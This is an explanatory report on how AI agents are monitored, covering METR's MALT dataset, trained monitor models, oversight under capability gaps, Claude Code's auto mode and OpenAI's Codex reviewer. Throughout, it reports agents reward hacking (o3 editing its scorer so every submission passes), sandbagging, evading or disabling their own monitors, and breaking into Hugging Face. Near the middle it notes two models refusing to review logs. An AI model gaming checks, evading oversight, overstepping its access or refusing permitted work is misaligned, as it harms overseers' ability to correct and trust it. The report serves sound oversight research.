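### Reading an agent's transcript

Misuse of a chatbot is often visible in a single request, but an agent's misbehaviour may only become clear from many steps together. *MALT* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a dataset for testing monitors on this harder problem. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

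The two main kinds of misbehaviour are reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could. In one case of reward hacking, METR asked an agent to speed up a program that trained a model, and the agent submitted the original model as if the program had just trained it. METR found 103 transcripts in which models cheated without being told to. It found no natural cases of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning.

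Correct labels were expensive to get here too. Contractors and METR's staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts, and METR presumed that the other 8,229 were harmless. It estimates that about 6% of the presumed labels are wrong, or nearly 500 transcripts, so it measured its monitors only on the reviewed ones.

The monitors were ordinary language models with instructions describing what to look for. The best monitor scored a transcript with reward hacking higher than a harmless one about 96% of the time, and a transcript with sandbagging higher than a harmless one 91% of the time. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, the best monitors caught between 80% and 90% of the misbehaviour.

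Detecting sandbagging depended on seeing the agent's reasoning, because an agent that fails on purpose may submit work that looks like an honest failure. For reward hacking, the reasoning made little difference, since the cheating is usually visible in the code. METR also rewrote the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer or a mixture of languages, but this had little effect on the monitors.

METR found most natural examples through unusual scores, searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and automatic classification. Cheating that all of these methods missed is missing from the known cases, and it may also be harder for a monitor to notice. The prompted examples were often obvious. METR therefore doesn't regard a good result on MALT as sufficient evidence that a monitor can detect real risks.

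A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with newer models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. According to *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary on the news site OpenTools, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. If that is right, a more expensive model could catch only slightly more of the reward hacking in these tests than this older one did.

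In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving programming problems. The model edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and described the plan in its reasoning. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. Different instructions might have prevented the refusals, but the researchers kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

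The 80% figure for sandbagging may not hold for models that hide it well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from harmless ones.

### False alarms and estimates of prevalence

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they had to sort through. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if 4% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. Reviewers could cope with that, but if misbehaviour were as rare as in the running example, the same auditor would raise about 625 false alarms for every real catch.

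Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. They consider them extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An auditor can do this even if most of its flags are wrong, provided that its error rates are known. If r is its recall, q its false-positive rate and F the share of transcripts it flags, the share that really contain misbehaviour is

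p = (F − q) / (r − q).

Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8% of a large set of transcripts. Then about (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 4% of the transcripts contain misbehaviour. Nobody has to check which flags are right to get this estimate, but someone must have measured the auditor's error rates on similar transcripts. If the agents have changed since then, the estimate may be wrong.

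When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms distort this estimate as they do in a random audit. If one transcript in 10,000 contained misbehaviour and the true false-positive rate were 5.1% rather than the assumed 5%, the company would estimate that about 14 in 10,000 contained it.

### Training a small monitor to weigh both explanations

Running a leading model on every transcript is expensive, so researchers in 2026 tried training smaller open models as monitors. The monitors read only the agent's actions, such as commands and file edits. They didn't see its stated reasoning, because that can be misleading and may not always be available.

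A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote an assessment of each training transcript. It listed suspicious actions, gave the best innocent explanation and the best explanation involving a hidden aim, and weighed the two before choosing a score. If the score contradicted the known label, Gemini had to write a new assessment with guidance based on that label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the assessments, and the researchers kept the best one for each transcript if it was good enough. The small models learned from up to 8,700 examples to write similar assessments. Some of them then went through reinforcement learning, which added much less than the imitation did.

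The researchers tested the monitors on six collections of transcripts unlike those used in training. A version of Qwen3.5-27B trained as a monitor detected scheming and sabotage better than small models without that training, such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. It also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose assessments it had learned from, because the researchers had used known labels to filter out many of Gemini's mistakes.

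Large models without special training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still detected more than the trained Qwen monitor, but they cost much more. The Qwen monitor costs about $2.78 per 1,000 transcripts. If the company's agents take 100 actions per session, the company has 10,000 transcripts a day and would pay about $28 to check them all.

When people review a monitor's flags, their time costs far more than the monitor. At a 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would have 500 false alarms a day, which would take about 83 hours at 10 minutes each, and reading a whole session would probably take longer than 10 minutes. A monitor that cost ten times as much, or about $250 more a day, but had a 4% false-positive rate at the same recall would save about 17 hours of skilled work a day. A small monitor makes most sense where a second model, rather than a person, checks its flags, or where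 the company couldn't otherwise afford to check everything.

The researchers measured performance over false-positive rates from 0% to 20%. At 20%, the company would have 2,000 false alarms a day. So a monitor can rank well on this measure and still perform differently from other monitors at the low rates the company could handle.

More training examples improved the monitors, quickly at first and then more slowly. Adding examples that differed most from the existing ones helped most, which is a reason to choose varied examples for careful labeling as well as labeling more of them. Larger models also did better within each model family.

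The scores became much less trustworthy on unfamiliar transcripts. The researchers checked this for two earlier models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a monitor's score, scaled from 0 to 1, and the correct answer. Zero is perfect, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. On familiar kinds of transcript, the two models were almost equal, with Brier scores of 0.034 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.033 for the one with 32 billion. On unfamiliar kinds, the smaller model's Brier score rose to 0.196 and the larger model's to 0.134.

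### When the agent is more capable than its monitor

Two studies have examined how much worse oversight becomes when agents become more capable than their monitors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about 9% of the points available in their games.

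In the model, general capability is separate from skill at a particular oversight game. Skill rises with general capability only over a middle range. Below that range, a system is too weak to play the game at all, and above it, extra capability no longer helps. The same capability gap can therefore matter a lot in one game and hardly at all in another.

The study fitted this model to four games, then used it to analyse a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points in general capability, the calculated chances of success were:

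| Oversight game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Smaller steps make each round of oversight easier, but failures add up over the rounds, as they do in repeated distillation. Debate's large advantage suggests the form of oversight may matter as much as the size of the capability gap. But these figures come from games and an extrapolated model, so they are poor estimates of how often a company's monitor would fail.

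METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested the gap directly with agents and monitors. The agents had an ordinary task and a secret side task, and monitors that knew only about the ordinary task read the transcripts. METR compared the models by time horizon, which is roughly how long humans need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. It set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent transcripts.

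More capable monitors caught more of the side tasks, and more capable agents evaded detection more often. When the monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's was a useful predictor of how often an agent completed its side task without being flagged. Suppose a company's agent and monitor both have a time horizon of two hours. If the company replaces the agent with one that has an eight-hour horizon, the ratio rises from 1 to 4, and it should expect the old monitor to miss more side tasks.

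Access to the agent's reasoning made up for some of the difference. When GPT-5 completed the side task, the monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time with it. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and the monitors already caught it very often without them.

Limited capability explains only some of the monitors' misses. They often identified the unrelated activity but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag, and some of the strongest monitors excused odd behaviour that METR thinks a person would have questioned. Clearer instructions might therefore recover some of the lost detection at almost no cost, as they did in *The Oversight Gap*.

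METR used only six ordinary tasks and nine side tasks, and made little effort to get the best performance from either the agents or the monitors. Most agents acted conspicuously, and only a few disguised their actions skillfully. An agent with more practice at concealment could be harder to catch than you would expect from its time horizon.

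## Records from deployed systems

The experiments left out much of what makes oversight difficult inside a company, such as reviewers with other work to finish, agents that run for days, and warnings that reach one team but not another. Records from deployed systems include all of this, with real workloads and delays. But they can't show how often a monitor misses harm, because a failure that nobody noticed leaves no record, so figures for recall still have to come from cases that someone collected or invented. Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which built the systems, sell them and decided what to publish.

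### How people answer approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Users' other habits are more informative. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they object when they have something substantial to judge. But in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous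 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let their coding agent run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything.

To measure how much these approvals catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Anthropic also ran its automatic classifier on the same commands.

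| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

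The testers also became less attentive. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But their own code was not at risk, and they did not have ten minutes and an AI assistant to review each command. The experiment measured quick, routine approval, which is much weaker than careful review.

### A classifier in place of the user

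In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode handles the agent's actions as follows:

- Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with narrow exceptions that the user has chosen.
- Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the changes later.
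- A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
- If that answer is to block, the same model considers the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier missed more actions that overstepped the agent's instructions. When Anthropic gave it only the commands, it missed fewer of these but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

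Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overstepping and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, the reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct catches of overstepping. In the running example, the quick answer alone would stop about 85,000 harmless actions a day and catch 93 of the 100 harmful ones. Adding the reasoning step would reduce these to about 4,000 false alarms and 83 catches. Anthropic's second stage nearly matches the one assumed in the earlier calculation, which flags 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

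Careful review of the remaining flags would still take about 680 hours a day, so auto mode returns most of them to the agent. The agent gets the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. A person must step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If errors were independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless 100-action sessions, but each false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

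The 17% miss rate for real overstepping is uncertain. It is based on only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overstepping that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The error lies in judging what the user wanted, so a better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't fix it. Anthropic tried to correct it with different instructions but found none that were worth the side effects.

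The miss rate also depends on who chooses the cases. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. Across those attacks and others that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Exempting such edits reduces the number of checks, but it can let harmful changes through when a file controls something outside the project.

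Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, a web page or other source contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average when the latest Claude models ran without permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

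Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode include six with serious harm. If the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, and flag 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones in total, the shares are 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe.

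Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully. Auto mode is still a large improvement, even with the 17% miss rate, for the many users who had switched the checks off.

### What overseeing an agent asks of people

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study from the research institute Data & Society, found that careful review is harder than reading a command and pressing a button. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other agents on ordinary research tasks.

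In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's steps. A learned overseer that scored only final answers would have rewarded the agent and encouraged it to take the same shortcut on data where one fly's speed is far from the average.

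The laboratory's lead researcher also used a quick visual check. A walking fly alternates its left and right front legs, so lines plotting their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. The check takes seconds and needs no record of the agent's reasoning. But it can miss an indexing error made when the agent moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one. This error shifts every label by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible. An expert can design a check this quick, but still has to know which errors it misses.

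Full records don't solve the problem either, because someone has to read them. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, three times as long as the running example allows for a whole review.

Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it and intervene in time. Developers often provide approval prompts and pause buttons but do less to make the agent's work understandable, which overseers need in order to know when to pause it. They recommend that organisations give overseers more time, training and authority, all of which make careful review more expensive. Their evidence comes from a few detailed cases of laboratory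 test tasks, so it shows how reviewers miss things but not how often.

### Monitoring across a company

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside those limits. Trębacz and colleagues describe an automatic reviewer that decides whether to give this approval in place of the user. The reviewer is a separate agent that uses GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. It considers the user's request, the security rules and the likely effect of the action.

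In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713.
- The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

At these rates, the company in the running example would run 72,000 automatic reviews a day and refer 300 actions to people. At ten minutes each, those referrals would take 50 hours a day, compared with 12,000 hours if people carefully reviewed every action outside the sandbox. Most of the saving in model computation comes from the sandbox, because 93% of actions run there without review.

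The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It caught 99.3% of invented attempts to hijack the agent in the categories that OpenAI considered central, and 90.2% when OpenAI included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to actions that weren't serious enough to refuse.

The test for false alarms used requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer seldom interrupts work that users would have allowed. It is weaker evidence that the work was safe, because people also approve dangerous work, as Anthropic's testers did with 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

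The automatic reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, and a request can look harmless when an agent is hiding its purpose. OpenAI therefore also uses monitors that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), before July 2026 these monitors covered "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use and many of the company's largest training runs. They did not cover the security evaluations in which the agents broke into Hugging Face.

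OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, it also requires monitoring whenever they use tools in ordinary work. It extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as having a "significant compute cost". Monitoring everything may be far cheaper than human review, but it is still a substantial alignment tax at this scale.

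OpenAI tells developers that its customer monitoring system reviews an agent's actions while the agent continues working, and can stop the conversation when it finds a possible problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

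Flag counts from such a system are hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, and other tests support that view. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to. If the monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has no evidence that detection drops that much in ordinary use, but it would need a way to find unflagged misbehaviour to rule this out.

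In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and it acknowledged a gap in enforcing monitoring on workloads that agents launch (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). Some of these workloads ran unmonitored, although the agents themselves were still monitored. In the two cases that OpenAI described in detail, no automatic system stopped the agent, and neither case was rated severe enough to page the security team immediately.

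OpenAI already required automatic review for all internal use of Codex, and it has now given the reviewer specific instructions to protect monitoring. It also plans to require evidence that each category of workload has adequate monitoring, and to shut down workloads that don't meet this requirement. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or have a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions could fix excessive zeal, but a tendency to evade monitoring would make it much riskier to let agents set up the systems that oversee other agents.

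### How long detection took

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident gives a rare record of detection delay. The dates are all from 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of unauthorised communication and internet access by agents |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
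| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents' activity to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alert. The agents in the running example would take about 9,000,000 actions in nine days. The delay calculated earlier for a busy review team was minutes or hours because that calculation assumed that a case entered the queue as soon as something went wrong.

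Much of the delay in July came before there was a case to review. OpenAI hadn't applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these evaluations, and the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't have fixed either problem. A faster overseer would have helped only if OpenAI had run it on the evaluations and its alerts had reached someone who understood them.

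OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it isn't an independent test, because OpenAI used its investigation of the incident to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor tuned on a known failure should detect that failure, so the result gives less information about whether it would detect the next one. A developer also needs to know how many false alarms the improved monitor raises before relying on it to page staff.

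For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, an agent could continue while overloaded or unsure reviewers tried to understand a warning. Even with this limit, the fleet in the running example takes about 21,000 actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the human delay but make each false alarm more disruptive.

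### Reading the transcripts afterwards

Once a company knows about an incident, it can afford to review it much more thoroughly than everyday work. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research, which took part, reports that OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. About 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 had joined the attack.

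beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's summary, names three investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. If all three had spent eight hours a day reading, they would have had less than nine minutes for each transcript. Some of the agents had run for several days, so nobody could have read all of their work in that time.

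The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that there was too much data to understand the incident without relying heavily on AI tools, especially when looking at the agents as a group. The models classified and analysed the transcripts, which let the investigators look for patterns that no person could have assembled by hand. Greenblatt concluded that researchers still lack good ways to oversee what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve.

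He also wrote that the AI readers were about as capable as the agents they examined. A weaker, more trusted model might not have understood the agents' work, while a similarly capable one might have made the same mistakes as the agents. Goel and colleagues found such shared mistakes among models that judged exam answers.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An AI reader could summarise a faked transcript perfectly and still give a false account of what happened. To detect fakes, investigators need a second source, such as logs the agents can't change.

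METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, which pay for the use of models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is less than $400 per transcript, but roughly 100,000 times the per-transcript cost of the small Qwen monitor in the previous section. The comparison is loose because the incident transcripts were extremely long and the credits paid for many kinds of analysis. At $300 a session, the company in the running example would spend $3 million a day to examine all 10,000 of its daily sessions this way. A 1% random audit would cost $30,000 a day, not counting staff.

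OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR could therefore study how the agents behaved during the attack, but the warnings that OpenAI missed in May were outside its scope.

### How the records compare with the experiments

In the deployment records, as in the experiments, a quick first check leaves only a fraction of cases for a second check that uses more compute. But some of the experimental cascades detected as much as the large classifier alone, whereas auto mode's second stage lowers recall on overstepping from about 93% to 83%. The task may explain part of the difference, because deciding whether a user has consented to an action is harder than recognising a question about biological weapons, and the second stage has to reject many false alarms without losing the real ones.

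Miss rates varied with the test in both settings. DeepMind's selected probe missed 3% of very long attacks but 42% of attacks that an AI had rewritten. Auto mode's miss rate ranged from 5.7% on invented leaks to 81% on Machine Heart's ambiguous cases. A single recall figure for a company's monitor applies only to the cases it was measured on, and the company's own agents may fail in other ways.

People also performed poorly in both tasks. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers with about 20 minutes per question became more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were wrong. Anthropic's testers had much less time and approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The tasks are too different to compare accuracy directly, but both results are reasons not to treat a human approval as proof of careful review.

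Whether a monitor benefits from reading an agent's reasoning probably depends on the kind of failure it is looking for. In METR's earlier experiments, monitors caught more of GPT-5's secret side tasks when they could read its reasoning, while Anthropic's classifier worked better without the agent's explanations. An agent pursuing a secret task may reveal it in its reasoning, whereas one that oversteps while trying to help may offer a sincere and persuasive justification. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary.

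The records add most to the experiments on coverage, the share of actions that a monitor checks. Experimenters normally run the monitor on every transcript, but OpenAI's monitors were absent from the July evaluations and from some workloads that its agents launched later. A monitor that has 90% recall and covers 80% of a company's actions catches 72% of the harmful actions if they are spread evenly, and none if they all fall in the other 20%. Developers can't assume an even spread, because new and experimental work is more likely to go wrong and more likely to lack monitoring.

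None of these records tests whether random audits deter misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues' audit experiment improved a small chat model's answers, but METR's investigation began with a known incident, and Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Measuring how much these systems miss in ordinary use would require randomly auditing the actions they allowed.
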